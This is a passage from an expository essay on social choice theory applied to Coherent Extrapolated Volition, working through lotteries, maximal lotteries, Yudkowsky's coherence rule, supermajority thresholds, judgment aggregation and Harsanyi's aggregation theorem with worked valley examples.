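Every rule so far picks a single winner. A rule can instead return a lottery over the options. *Random dictatorship* draws one person, with equal chances for all, and carries out that person's first choice. In the valley this gives the reserve a probability of 4/12, farmland 3/12 and the town 5/12. For CEV, the AI would draw one person out of billions and do what that person would want after extrapolation.

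Random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and adopts their first choice, gives each group a chance of deciding the outcome in proportion to its size. It never picks an option that everyone ranks below some other option, because no such option is anyone's first choice. It also satisfies consistency. Adding clones of an option splits that option's chance among them and leaves all other chances unchanged. The rule gives people no reason to lie about their rankings, which matters when people can influence what the AI believes about them.

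Random dictatorship has an advantage when options turn up one at a time, as they might for an AI that keeps thinking of new futures. Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Distortion in Online Voting*, study elections in which the rule must either keep its current choice or switch to each new option as it appears, and can never return to an option it has rejected. Random dictatorship draws one person at the start and switches whenever that person prefers the new option. At every stage, each option has the same chance of being the current choice as if all the options so far had been available from the start.

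The main drawback of random dictatorship is that a compromise that is everyone's close second choice has no chance of winning. It also gives every extreme wish some chance, so if one person in a thousand would still want something catastrophic after extrapolation, the catastrophe has a probability of one in a thousand.

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, concede that using lotteries in high-stakes elections would be highly controversial. They think chance suits repeated decisions, such as where colleagues have lunch, because luck evens out over time. CEV might make its largest choices only once, in which case luck couldn't even out. They also note that the probabilities can be read as shares of something divisible. Five-twelfths of the valley could be town, and an AI could divide the resources of the future in the same way. Dividing works as long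 as people care mainly about their own share, but it doesn't help someone who can't bear what a neighbour does with theirs.

### Maximal lotteries

If 51 of 100 people prefer one of two options, random dictatorship chooses that option with 51% probability, while majority rule always chooses it. A *maximal lottery* extends majority rule to three or more options and uses chance only where majority preferences form a cycle. No option or other lottery beats it by majority on average.

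The valley's maximal lottery follows from its majority margins. The reserve beats farmland by 6 people, the town beats the reserve by 4, and farmland beats the town by 2. Call the probabilities of the three uses r, f and t. If we draw a use from the lottery and put it to a vote against a fixed opponent, the average margin is:

- against the reserve, 4t − 6f
- against farmland, 6r − 2t
- against the town, 2f − 4r

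The lottery is maximal if none of these is negative. Now multiply the first line by r, the second by f and the third by t, and add them up. Everything cancels and the total is always zero. If all three probabilities are positive and no margin is negative, every margin must therefore be exactly zero. That gives t = 3r and f = 2r, and since the probabilities add up to 1, the reserve gets 1/6, farmland 1/3 and the town 1/2. (Leaving out any of the three uses fails. Without the reserve, for instance, the second line forces t to be zero, and farmland for certain loses to the reserve.)

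Each use's chance is proportional to the margin between the other two. The town has the highest chance because only farmland beats it, and farmland loses heavily to the reserve. Farmland has twice the reserve's chance even though the fewest people rank it first.

One can also see the lottery as a strategy in a game between two players. Each names an option, and the player whose option wins the majority vote collects the margin of victory from the other. A player who always names the town loses to one who names farmland. A player who names the three uses at random, with chances 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, breaks even on average whatever the other names. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that every game of this kind has such a strategy, so every profile has a maximal lottery. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandt 2022) works through the same numbers.

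When there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery gives it probability 1. An option that everyone likes less than some other option gets probability 0. Brandl and colleagues proved that, among rules that return lotteries, maximal lotteries are the only ones that meet the Condorcet criterion, consistency and independence of clones. Their proof also requires that the output vary continuously with the profile and be unique for nearly every profile. Allowing chance resolves the conflict in the example of the merging valleys. The original twelve now choose a lottery instead of choosing the town outright, and the neighbours choose something else, so consistency doesn't constrain the merged result.

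Brandt describes a procedure that approaches the maximal lottery without anyone writing down a full ranking. An urn holds many balls, each labelled with an option. In each round, a random person draws two balls, says which option they prefer, and relabels the other ball with that option. Very occasionally, someone gives a randomly chosen ball a random label, so that no option disappears for good. After many rounds, the shares of labels in the urn stay close to a maximal lottery nearly all the time. An AI could use a similar procedure if it could work out how an extrapolated person would compare two futures, but not how they would rank all of them.

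One weakness of maximal lotteries for CEV is that small changes in the profile can move them a long way. If two of the four people who rank R, F, T came to prefer the town to farmland, the town would become the Condorcet winner and its chance would jump from 1/2 to 1. Random dictatorship would give the same odds, because nobody's first choice would have changed. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which uses these lotteries to compare AI models, finds the same sensitivity to the mix of people judging. Its remedy is to choose the lottery with the best worst case over a range of plausible mixes. An AI with uncertain estimates of what people would want could do the same, but it would have to decide which mixes are plausible.

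The other weakness is that adding an option can give a chance to another option that had none. When the reserve and the town are the only options, the town wins by 8 to 4 and the reserve has no chance. Adding farmland raises the reserve's chance to 1/6. If the AI had already done something that ruled out the reserve for good, it couldn't give the reserve that chance.

### Lotteries over lotteries

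Maximal lotteries still use only rankings, and *distortion* measures how much total utility this may lose. It is the total utility of the best option divided by the average total utility of what the rule picks, in the worst case that fits the rankings. Ghasemi and colleagues summarise the known results for the case where each person's utilities over m options add up to 1. The distortion of any rule that doesn't use chance grows at least in proportion to m², while that of the best rules that do use chance grows in proportion to √m, which is a thousand when there are a million possible futures.

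The worst-case bounds are far better if people and options are points in a space and each person's loss is their distance from the chosen option. The expected total loss under random dictatorship is then at most three times the lowest possible, however many options there are. But both models assume that different people's preferences can be measured on a common scale, and there is no guarantee that extrapolated preferences about the future can be represented as distances.

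Garrabrant gives a clear example of this failure. Three people can choose one of themselves as leader or have no leader, which Garrabrant calls anarchy. Each person gets utility 1 from leading, 0 from either of the others leading, and 0.1 from anarchy. In a vote between anarchy and any one candidate, the other two people prefer anarchy. Anarchy is therefore the Condorcet winner, and the maximal lottery picks it with certainty. But all three would prefer to draw the leader by lot, which would give each of them an expected utility of 1/3.

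No rule that uses only rankings can reliably avoid this, because the rankings would be the same if anarchy were worth 0.9 to everyone. In that case, anarchy would be the right choice.

Garrabrant's solution is to treat lotteries as candidates. A *lottery-lottery* is a lottery whose prizes are lotteries over the original options. To compare two of them, we draw one lottery from each and a person at random, then check which lottery gives that person the higher expected utility. A lottery-lottery is maximal if, against every other, it wins this comparison at least as often as it loses. The rule uses each person's utility function only to determine which of two lotteries that person prefers, so it never adds one person's utilities to another's.

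Anarchy now loses, since all three people prefer the even draw. But two of them would rather toss a coin between themselves. The person they left out can then offer one of them a 60% chance and keep 40%, which also wins two votes. The person now left out can offer an even split to the one with 40%, and so on for ever. The rule needs the outer lottery because majority preferences over these deals form cycles.

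This example has the same structure as the Colonel Blotto game, in which two officers each divide an army among several battlefields and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. The three people are the battlefields and their chances of leading are the troops. In the known solution for three equal battlefields, each officer divides the army at random so that the share sent to each battlefield is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2/3. The three people therefore draw a deal at random in the same way, then draw a leader according to that deal, and each of them leads with probability 1/3.

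Whether a maximal lottery-lottery exists for every profile is a harder question. In *Open Problem in Voting Theory* (2022), Garrabrant proves that one exists if we allow only a finite set of lotteries, by treating the comparison as a game and taking its equilibrium. The proof fails for the full, infinite set because a tiny change in a lottery can flip someone's vote, and the standard theorems about infinite games require payoffs that change continuously. He conjectured that maximal lottery-lotteries always exist. He computed two approximations for three voters and three candidates, and the finer one gave each candidate nearly the same chance of winning as the coarser one (about 26%, 42% and 32%). He called this slight evidence that the approximations converge. A commenter proposed a proof and then withdrew it.

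In 2024 the LessWrong writer lorxus published a proof that "geometrically" maximal lottery-lotteries exist, then argued in a sequel that they are not unique. Neither post settles Garrabrant's conjecture, because lorxus changed the definition so that one lottery-lottery is better than another if it gives a higher geometric mean of people's expected utilities (for n people, the nth root of their product). Existence then follows quickly, since a continuous quantity on a closed and bounded set always reaches a maximum. In a later note, lorxus said the work was not quite about the same thing as Garrabrant's.

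The changed rule is Nash's solution to the bargaining problem. It is no longer a majority rule, because an option that most people rank first can lose.

The argument against uniqueness consists partly of sketches, and lorxus offers it as provisional. Non-uniqueness also matters less than it seems to. Under the new definition, people care only about the overall probability of each option, so many different lottery-lotteries are equivalent, just as two coin tosses and one draw from four cards can give the same odds. Solutions can differ only in ways people don't care about, because every solution must give each person the same expected utility. If two solutions gave people different expected utilities, averaging them would produce a higher geometric mean.

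### The united 51%

Thomas Cederborg objected in 2025 that under any rule that meets the Condorcet criterion, a united 51% gets whatever it wants at the expense of the other 49%, even if its preference is mild. This is true because an option that 51% put first beats every other option head to head.

To see how widely the objection applies, suppose 100 people form two groups, one of 51 and one of 49. The groups can live side by side, the smaller can serve the larger, or the larger can serve the smaller. Everyone gives utility 1 to being served by the other group, 0.9 to living side by side, and 0 to serving. Compared with living side by side, each person gains only 0.1 by being served but loses 0.9 by serving.

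| Rule | Output | Expected utility in the group of 51 | Expected utility in the group of 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny, ranked pairs, maximal lotteries | The 49 serve | 1 | 0 |
| Garrabrant's lottery-lotteries | The 49 serve | 1 | 0 |
| Random dictatorship | The 49 serve with probability 51%, the 51 serve with probability 49% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Geometric version | Side by side | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Maximal lotteries give no protection, because they pick a Condorcet winner with certainty. Lottery-lotteries also fail, which is more surprising because they take utility functions as input. The 51 prefer certain domination to every lottery that includes anything else, so certain domination wins every comparison by 51 to 49. The rule ignores the fact that they would lose only 0.1 by living side by side.

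Dropping the Condorcet criterion isn't enough to protect the 49. Plurality and instant runoff also choose the outcome in which they serve. So does Borda's rule, which gives that outcome 102 points and living side by side 100. But Borda's rule would choose living side by side if someone listed a second, slightly worse version of it.

Under a maximal lottery, 51% of humanity could make the others serve them without agreeing on one favourite future. Suppose they agree only that every future in which the others serve them is better than every future in which the others don't, and disagree about all the details. The lottery then gives no chance to any future in which the others don't serve them. If it did, moving that probability onto futures in which the others do would produce a lottery that beats the original by majority on average.

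Extrapolated people might not want to dominate anybody, but under these rules even a slight preference for domination that survives reflection is enough if a majority shares it.

Random dictatorship technically avoids the objection, since no majority can be sure of getting its way. But the result in this example is still terrible, because somebody always ends up serving. Both groups would be far better off living side by side, but that option has no chance of being chosen because it is nobody's first choice. Proportional chances protect a minority from certain defeat, but they don't make anyone consider how their first choice affects other people.

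A lottery can also be a safeguard on another rule. *On guarantees, vetoes, and random dictators* studies what a procedure can guarantee each participant whatever the others do. One design adds a final round to any rule, in which any participant can reject the proposed outcome and force a random draw with equal chances for all outcomes. In the example, that draw is worth about 0.63 to everyone, so the 49 would reject serving for certain but accept living side by side. The 51 could still push for a lottery between those two outcomes, but any of the 49 would reject it if the chance of serving was above about 30%.

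The safeguard loses most of its value when the options are possible futures, because a future picked uniformly at random would almost certainly be dreadful for everyone. People would accept nearly any proposal to avoid it, so anyone willing to use the veto could threaten everyone else.

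## Acting only where people agree

The voting rules above always pick an outcome, and under most of them a united 51% can get what it wants even when that harms the other 49%. Under the coherence rule in the 2004 CEV paper, the AI acts only where there is strong agreement and no strong opposition, and otherwise leaves things alone.

### The coherence rule

Yudkowsky builds the rule from two quantities. *Coherence* measures the agreement behind a wish. It rises as more people actively share the wish, or hold it with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy, and falls as more people actively oppose it. *Influence* is how much the AI steers events in the service of coherent wishes, and more influence requires more coherence.

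Three things make a wish count for less:

- *Muddle*, as before, is self-contradiction, such as refusing a banana if offered one and complaining if not.
- *Spread* is unpredictability. The best extrapolation may give only a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow.
- *Distance* is the difficulty of explaining the wish to the person's present self. At short distance the person would readily agree after an explanation. At long distance they would find the wish incomprehensible.

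Yudkowsky called these quantities ad hoc and expected to replace them. In his example, a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, unmuddled preference of 10%.

The rule also makes it easier to prevent something than to do it, because muddle, spread and distance weaken a wish to do something faster than a wish to prevent it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can follow. Yudkowsky thinks the AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, but should probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Steering humanity into a narrow slice of its possible futures also takes much more consensus than ruling out a narrow slice.

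If people's wishes do not cohere, Yudkowsky would let the AI extrapolate somewhat further or try one other order of evaluation. If that also fails, the AI must give up. He limits the number of attempts because programmers who tried many versions could pick the one they liked. Arbital adds that after a dozen attempts, the version that finally passed would probably be the first one whose flaws nobody could see.

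Yudkowsky expected some coherence because the opposing wishes of Catholics and Protestants in Belfast who hate each other cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. But hatreds cancel only if they are mutual and about equally strong. A large group's contempt for a small one cancels only if the small group's opposition carries enough weight to match it.

Yudkowsky demoted the coherence rule two days after drafting it, because he worried about inertia. A starting rule built on compromise is almost impossible to remove, because people would have to compromise on how to remove it. But the paper offers no other test of agreement, so the coherence rule is still the one to examine.

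### The rule as a formula

Yudkowsky gives no formula. The following is a reconstruction, and others would fit his description too. The AI acts on a proposal if

sum over supporters of (strength × clarity) > k × sum over opponents of (strength × clarity) + t

Strength is how much the person cares. Clarity is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as muddle, spread and distance increase. It falls more slowly for opponents than for supporters. The multiplier k is at least 1, which makes blocking a proposal easier than starting one. The hurdle t is at least zero and rises as the proposal aims at a narrower range of possible futures.

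If sixty supporters each have strength 1 and muddle halves their weight, they contribute a total of 60 × 1 × 0.5 = 30. Ten clear-headed opponents of strength 5 contribute a total of 10 × 5 × 1 = 50, so they block the proposal even if k is 1 and t is 0. Without the muddle, the supporters would contribute 60, and the proposal would pass with k = 1 but fail with k = 1.2 or more.

The 5 in this example is an interpersonal comparison, meaning that the issue matters five times as much to each opponent as to each supporter. On another scale, the opponents might have strength 2.5, and their total of 25 would lose to the supporters' 30. Extrapolated preferences alone cannot determine which scale is right, and the 2004 paper does not give a common scale.

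With k = 1, t = 0 and full clarity for everyone, the formula is majority voting with each vote weighted by the voter's stake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that this rule maximises total utility when there are two options. Raising k or t gives up some of that utility to reduce the risk of acting wrongly.

Counting how strongly people prefer each option can also prevent cycles. If strengths are differences between utilities on a common scale, counted without discounting, support exceeds opposition only when the proposal raises total utility. Total utility cannot rise at every step of a cycle, because a cycle ends at the outcome where it began.

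The discount for muddle spoils this. Suppose one person values the reserve at 8, farmland at 4 and the town at 0, while another values the town at 6, farmland at 3 and the reserve at 0. The reserve beats farmland by 4 to 3, and farmland beats the town by 4 to 3. The reserve would beat the town by 8 to 6, but if the first person is muddled about that one comparison and counts for half in it, the town wins by 6 to 4, creating a cycle with only two people. Setting k at 4/3 or more removes the cycle, since neither 4-to-3 win is then large enough.

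### How much agreement rules out cycles

Requiring a larger majority also helps a rule that only counts how many people prefer one option to another. Suppose one option ranks above another only if more than a certain share of people prefer it. With m options, that share must be at least (m − 1)/m to rule out cycles whatever people's preferences are. John Craven proved in 1971, and John Ferejohn and David Grether in 1974, that this threshold is enough. In *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, Dietrich and List (2007) derive this result from a more general theorem.

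To prove this, suppose that every collective preference has the support of more than (m − 1)/m of the people, but there is still a cycle. The cycle has at most m links, such as "R above F". Fewer than 1/m of the people reject any given link, so the people who reject at least one link make up less than m × 1/m = 1 of the population, even if nobody rejects more than one. At least one person therefore accepts every link. That person prefers R to F, F to T and so on back to R, which is impossible if their ranking is transitive.

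Requiring less than unanimity does not rule out cycles. Suppose there are m equal groups of people and m options arranged in a circle. Each group starts its ranking at a different option and continues round the circle. For any two neighbouring options, every group prefers the first to the second, except the group that starts with the second. So (m − 1)/m of the people prefer each option to the next, and if that share is enough for a collective preference, the options form a cycle.

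With three options the hurdle is two thirds, so in the valley a collective preference needs nine of the twelve people. Only the preference for the reserve over farmland has that many, and the cycle disappears. But the hurdle rises quickly as the options multiply. For a population of eight billion it looks like this:

| Number of options | Share that must be exceeded | People who can block |
|---|---|---|
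| 3 | 66.7% | 2.7 billion |
| 10 | 90% | 800 million |
| 100 | 99% | 80 million |
| 1 million | 99.9999% | 8,000 |
| 8 billion or more | all but one person | 1 |

Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that expects between 78% and 82% of people to agree. Requiring 78% agreement rules out cycles only when there are four options or fewer. Humanity surely has more possible futures than members, so a rule that must exclude every cycle among those futures needs unanimity.

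More elaborate rules can't entirely avoid individual vetoes. *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules* (Blair and Pollak, 1982) shows that when there are more options than people, every rule that avoids cycles and satisfies unrestricted domain, independence and the Pareto condition lets some individual veto at least a certain number of the pairwise decisions.

These results concern the worst possible profile. If all rankings were equally likely, majority cycles would become more common as the number of people and options grew, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer. Extrapolated preferences are very unlikely to be spread evenly over all possible rankings. A designer could therefore choose a lower threshold and have the AI treat any cycle that occurs as another case where people's wishes fail to cohere.

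### Incomplete rankings and vetoes

A threshold rule can avoid cycles without being transitive. For example, it may rank R above F and F above T without ranking R above T. Arrow's theorem also does not apply to a rule that always returns a transitive ranking but sometimes leaves some pairs of options unranked, though such a rule must give one or more people a veto.

Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, considered rules that satisfy Arrow's unrestricted domain, independence and Pareto conditions and always return a transitive ranking, which may be incomplete. Weymark proved that every such rule has an oligarchy like those in Gibbard's theorem, but with stronger vetoes. If a member prefers one option to another, that member can stop the collective ranking from placing the less preferred option above or level with the other.

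The proof uses the same moves as the proof of Arrow's theorem. It starts with the smallest group that decides every pair, say one with nine members. One of them prefers the reserve to farmland and the other eight prefer farmland to the reserve. By independence, changing where people rank the town cannot affect how the collective ranks the other two uses. So we can have the one member put the town between the reserve and farmland, the eight put it last, and everyone outside the group put it first.

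All nine now prefer the reserve to the town, so the collective ranking puts the reserve above the town. If it also put farmland level with or above the reserve, then by transitivity it would put farmland above the town. Only the eight want that, and everyone else wants the opposite, so the eight would decide this pair on their own. A group that can do that for one pair can do it for all, which contradicts the assumption that nine is the smallest such group. The collective ranking must therefore put the reserve above farmland, so the single member has blocked the other eight.

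In Gibbard's oligarchies, the ranking must be complete, so such disagreements become ties. In Weymark's version, which allows incomplete rankings, the two options stay unranked. Here too, a rule that treats people alike must include everybody in the oligarchy. With a slightly stronger Pareto condition, the only rule left ranks one option at least as high as another exactly when every person does. In the valley, that rule would put the landfill last and leave the other three uses unranked relative to one another.

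Weymark describes this as a trade-off between spreading power widely and reaching conclusions. Allowing CEV to leave some questions undecided therefore avoids Arrow's theorem only by giving each of eight billion people a veto. The coherence rule avoids giving everyone a veto because it also uses the strength of people's wishes, which Arrow's independence condition forbids. Anyone who doubts that these strengths can be compared between people has to require something close to unanimity.

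### Agreement issue by issue

An AI might go through people's wishes one at a time, rather than compare whole futures, and act on those that enough people share, as in Arbital's contrast between paperclips and pizza toppings. This is difficult because wishes are logically connected. Theorists study this problem as *judgment aggregation*, the combining of people's yes-or-no judgments on linked statements.

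Suppose humanity divides into three equal groups, and everyone accepts that births must be restricted if people live as long as they like and the population is not allowed to grow.

| | People should live as long as they like | The population should not grow | Births should be restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second group | No | Yes | No |
| Third group | Yes | No | No |
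| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each group is consistent, but the majority's judgments contradict one another, so an AI could not carry out all three. The philosopher Philip Pettit called this the *discursive dilemma*. In 2002, he and Christian List proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule for combining people's judgments on two independent statements and their conjunction can accept every consistent and complete set of individual judgments, treat all people alike and all statements alike, and always return a consistent and complete set.

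CEV gives up completeness, since the AI may have no view on births. For this case, Dietrich and List give a threshold that matches the one for cycles. Let z be the size of the largest set of statements that are jointly inconsistent but become consistent if any one of them is dropped. A single threshold for all statements guarantees consistency exactly when it requires more than (z − 1)/z of the people to accept a statement. In the example, z is 3, so a statement needs more than two thirds, and none of the majorities in the table is that large.

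The reasoning is the same as for cycles. If more than (z − 1)/z of the people accepted each of z jointly inconsistent statements, somebody would accept all of them and so contradict themselves. A preference cycle is a special case, since "R is preferable to F", "F is preferable to T" and "T is preferable to R" are three such statements.

An AI with consistent goals can still commit itself to something that most people reject. Suppose that 40% of people want both long lives and a stable population, 30% want only long lives and 30% want only a stable population. Each wish has 70% support, but only 40% of people accept restrictions on births, and 60% oppose them. With a threshold of 70%, the AI adopts both wishes and takes no view on the restrictions. But carrying out both wishes brings the restrictions about.

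Dietrich and List prove that when z is above 2, unanimity is the only uniform threshold that rules this out. CEV's extra weight on "no" does not help as it stands, because neither of the popular wishes mentions births. The AI would have to work out what each wish implies in combination with the others, and count opposition to the consequence against the wishes that lead to it. It would then have to decide which of the two wishes to set aside.

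One way to decide is to take the issues in order and let earlier decisions bind later ones. The output is then always consistent, but it depends on the order. With the three equal groups and majority voting:

- If long lives and a stable population come first, the AI restricts births.
- If long lives and births come first, the population grows.
- If a stable population and births come first, people do not live as long as they like.

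Dietrich and List show that the order of decisions doesn't matter only if the threshold rule would have been consistent anyway and would already have accepted everything its decisions imply. For linked issues like these, with one threshold for all, that again requires unanimity. Yet an AI that acts on each agreement as soon as it finds one is following an order, even if nobody chose it.

### What happens when the AI stays silent

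When Arbital's AI leaves pizza toppings alone, they still depend on who orders, what the shop stocks and who can pay. This is harmless because each person can order their own pizza. But if twelve people have to share one pizza and the AI does not intervene, whoever places the order chooses the topping for everyone.

In the valley, the effect of silence depends on how people use the land now. Suppose that any change of use takes nine of the twelve votes:

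| Present use | Proposals to change | Final use |
|---|---|---|
| Farmland | The reserve gets 9 votes and passes; the town then gets 8 against the reserve and fails | Reserve |
| Reserve | The town gets 8 votes and farmland 3, and both fail | Reserve |
| Town | Farmland gets 7 votes and the reserve 4, and both fail | Town |

The preferences are the same in all three rows. A high threshold protects people who are content with the starting point. If the town is already there, the five people who want it need no allies to keep it. Among extrapolated people, a high threshold benefits those who like the world as the AI finds it.

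A further problem is that, for a powerful AI, there may be no clear line between acting and doing nothing. If it could cure a disease but refrains because 10% of people strongly object, the patients die as a result of the rule. Yudkowsky's distinction between avoiding and choosing slices of the future doesn't draw the line either, because avoiding 99 futures out of 100 is the same as choosing the last one. His rule allows for that by demanding more consensus to avoid a wider slice. But somebody then has to measure how wide a slice is, and the number of futures in it depends on how finely they describe the world, just as the number of clones of the town did.

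Arbital recommends acting in some cases where people disagree. In one of its examples, two people ask for juice and a helper can bring only one kind. The helper should look for a kind that both like or, failing that, bring one that one person likes and the other is lukewarm about, flipping a coin to decide whose preference wins. This is a sensible way to choose a juice, but it is a second rule, for cases where the coherence rule gives no answer. This fallback also affects the coherence rule, since anyone who prefers the coin flip to a proposal has a reason to withhold agreement.

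### Combining first or extrapolating first

How often the AI would have to refrain from acting depends on whether extrapolation makes people's values more alike. Stuart Armstrong, in the LessWrong post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, argues that it makes them diverge. A fundamentalist Christian, a total utilitarian (who wants the greatest possible sum of wellbeing), a Marxist and a libertarian may all treat their neighbours in much the same way. Their votes and donations differ more, and their plans for redesigning the universe would differ most, to the point that each might find the others' ideal universe terrible. Extrapolation makes people more like who they wish they were, which gives their ideals more weight and their everyday habits less. Armstrong would therefore combine people's volitions first and extrapolate the result.

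In the comments on Armstrong's post, Yudkowsky answered that extrapolated people would judge concrete situations rather than abstract visions. The AI would give them accurate predictions of what would happen, so they would be choosing between lives people would actually live. He admitted that he had not worked this point out in 2004. Another commenter expected extrapolated people to compromise, since cooperation has grown over history. A third objected that CEV is an algorithm rather than a continuation of historical trends.

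Nobody has evidence that would settle this. The deliberative polls covered only narrow questions, and even on those, people's rankings became more orderly but people did not agree more on the best option.

Ben Goertzel's *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010) leaves out extrapolation. Goertzel objects to an AI that overrides what people choose in favour of what they would supposedly choose. In Yudkowsky's story, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred. Goertzel changes it so that Fred wants to marry Susie because she reminds him of his mother. An AI that ruled out the marriage because a wiser Fred would regret it would take away Fred's chance to find out for himself.

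In Goertzel's method, the AI searches for one set of goals and beliefs that does well on four criteria: logical consistency, compactness, similarity to the sets that people actually hold, and evidence for its beliefs. He leaves many choices open, among them how to average the similarity, and regards this as an advantage. The choice of average matters a great deal. Suppose that three people's goals sit at 0, 0 and 9 on a line. Minimizing the total distance from all three gives 0, which is exactly what two of them want. Minimizing the total squared distance gives 3, and minimizing the greatest distance from anyone gives 4.5. Goertzel expected people to argue over such settings, and suspected that a precise version of CEV would have just as many.

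His method is easier to build than CEV, and he thought a simple version was feasible in 2010. But it includes people's present faults in the result, and he concedes that it would probably inherit more of the bad side of humanity than CEV would.

Combining first also allows agreements that rest on mistakes. If the AI combined the two duellists' wishes before correcting their beliefs about the odds, it would find a unanimous wish to fight. Under Armstrong's order, the AI could still correct the combined wish afterwards, but by then it may no longer be able to tell why each man wanted to fight. It is also unclear what it would mean for a combined wish to learn more or to become more the person it wished to be, since it does not belong to any one person.

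### Growing up together

CEV as written follows neither order strictly, since people influence one another during the extrapolation. Yudkowsky includes this influence partly to capture the social forces that make people kinder. He also says that the AI estimates the volition of a population, and that he describes individual minds only to define what the AI should approximate.

If people grow up together in the extrapolation, one person's resulting preferences depend on who else takes part, who talks to whom and for how long. Adding a million people could change what everyone else wants before the AI counts any preferences. This undermines the usual starting point of social choice theory, which applies a rule to a profile of preferences that already exists.

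A simple model shows how such a conversation can act as a voting rule. Two people disagree about how much of the valley to build on. One wants 0% and the other wants 100%. In every round, the first moves a tenth of the way towards the second, and the second moves three tenths of the way towards the first. After many rounds they agree on 25%. Under the coherence rule, they are now in complete agreement, but the 25% is a weighted average of their starting positions, in which the more stubborn person has three times the weight of the other.

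The weights depend on how easily each person gives way, which has no obvious connection with how much the issue matters to them or how good their reasons are. Yudkowsky partly allows for this, since he expects the AI to judge some social influences not worth extrapolating. Someone would still have to decide which ones, and that choice would affect the outcome.

One precaution is to run the conversation many times, varying who speaks first and which groups meet, and to count as agreement only what comes up in nearly every run. Yudkowsky's concept of spread applies when the results vary between runs. If people end at 25% in one run and 60% in another, their extrapolated volition on that question is unpredictable, and the AI should leave the question open.

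## Adding up utilities: Harsanyi's theorem

The coherence rule adds up the strength of people's wishes, but the 2004 CEV paper doesn't argue that adding is the right way to combine them. The economist John Harsanyi had already made an argument for adding in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Mongin and Pivato (2016) observe that Arrow's theorem most naturally concerns people who know for certain what each option amounts to. Harsanyi instead considered people who choose between lotteries, so his theorem takes utility functions as its inputs.

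### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem has three conditions:

1. Every person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, so each person has a utility function.
2. The collective preference over lotteries satisfies the same axioms, so it has a utility function too.
3. The collective preference respects unanimity, including unanimity about lotteries.

If all three hold, the collective utility U is a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

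U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

Here u₁ is the first person's utility and a₁ is that person's weight. The constant b does not affect any choice. An AI that met these conditions could not, for instance, multiply people's utilities together or maximise the utility of whoever is worst off.

The possible weights depend on how much "respecting unanimity" demands. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, sets out three versions:

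| Unanimity condition | Weights |
|---|---|
| If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the collective | Any, even negative |
| If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the collective | Zero or positive |
| The same, and if at least one person also strictly prefers it, so does the collective | All positive |

The indifference version is very weak. An AI that wanted the exact opposite of what people want would satisfy it.

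The weights are unique, apart from a common multiplier, if for every person there is some pair of lotteries where only that person prefers one to the other. Otherwise several sets of weights can describe the same collective preference. If Carol's utility is always the sum of Ann's and Bob's, giving the three of them weights of 1, 1 and 1 produces the same totals as 2, 2 and 0, or 3, 3 and −1. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) gives a case like this, where a negative weight doesn't mean that the collective works against anyone.

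### The proof

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) gives a proof that uses little more than multiplying probabilities. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing fruit. Both like bananas most and coconuts least, so we can give each of them a utility of 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. If Ann is indifferent between an apple and a gamble with a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut, her utility for an apple is 0.6. Suppose also that Bob's utility for a strawberry is 0.5.

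The collective utility of two bananas is 1, and that of two coconuts is 0. Let w be the collective utility if Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut, and v if Ann gets a coconut and Bob a banana. What is the collective utility if Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry?

1. Compare two lotteries. In one, a coin flip decides whether Ann and Bob both get the fruit they like (an apple and a strawberry) or both get coconuts. In the other, the coin decides which of them gets the fruit they like while the other gets a coconut. Ann has an even chance of an apple in both lotteries, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry in both. They are both indifferent, so the collective must be too.
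2. Two coconuts are worth 0, so the value of "apple and strawberry" must equal the value of "apple and coconut" plus the value of "coconut and strawberry".
3. Now give Bob a coconut whatever happens. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 60% chance of a banana, and Bob is unaffected. The collective must therefore be indifferent as well, so "apple and coconut" is worth 0.6w. By the same argument, "coconut and strawberry" is worth 0.5v.
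4. "Apple and strawberry" is therefore worth 0.6w + 0.5v.

The same steps work for any other fruit, so the collective utility is always w times Ann's utility plus v times Bob's. The weights w and v are the collective's valuations of giving one person the best fruit and the other the worst. The proof requires only that they add up to 1.

This proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can be combined with any outcome for Bob. Harsanyi's own proof relied on the same assumption without stating it, as Michael Resnik pointed out in 1983. The assumption fails for the valley, where Ann can't have a reserve while Bob has a town.

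Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, prove the theorem without it. Suppose Ann values the reserve, farmland and the town at 6, 4 and 0, Bob values them at 0, 4 and 6, and both value a quarry at 2. An even lottery between the reserve and the town is worth 3 to each of them, and so is an even lottery between farmland and the quarry. Since both people are indifferent between the two lotteries, unanimity requires the collective to be indifferent too. Its utility for the quarry must therefore equal its utility for the reserve plus its utility for the town, minus its utility for farmland.

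Every weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities, plus a constant, obeys the same equation. So if such a sum matches the collective utilities of the other three options, it also matches the quarry's. Here one always exists, because there are three values to match and three numbers to choose (Ann's weight, Bob's weight and the constant). With more people and options, we set aside every option whose collective utility is fixed by other options in this way, and a weighted sum can always match the rest.

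### Mennen's argument about CEV

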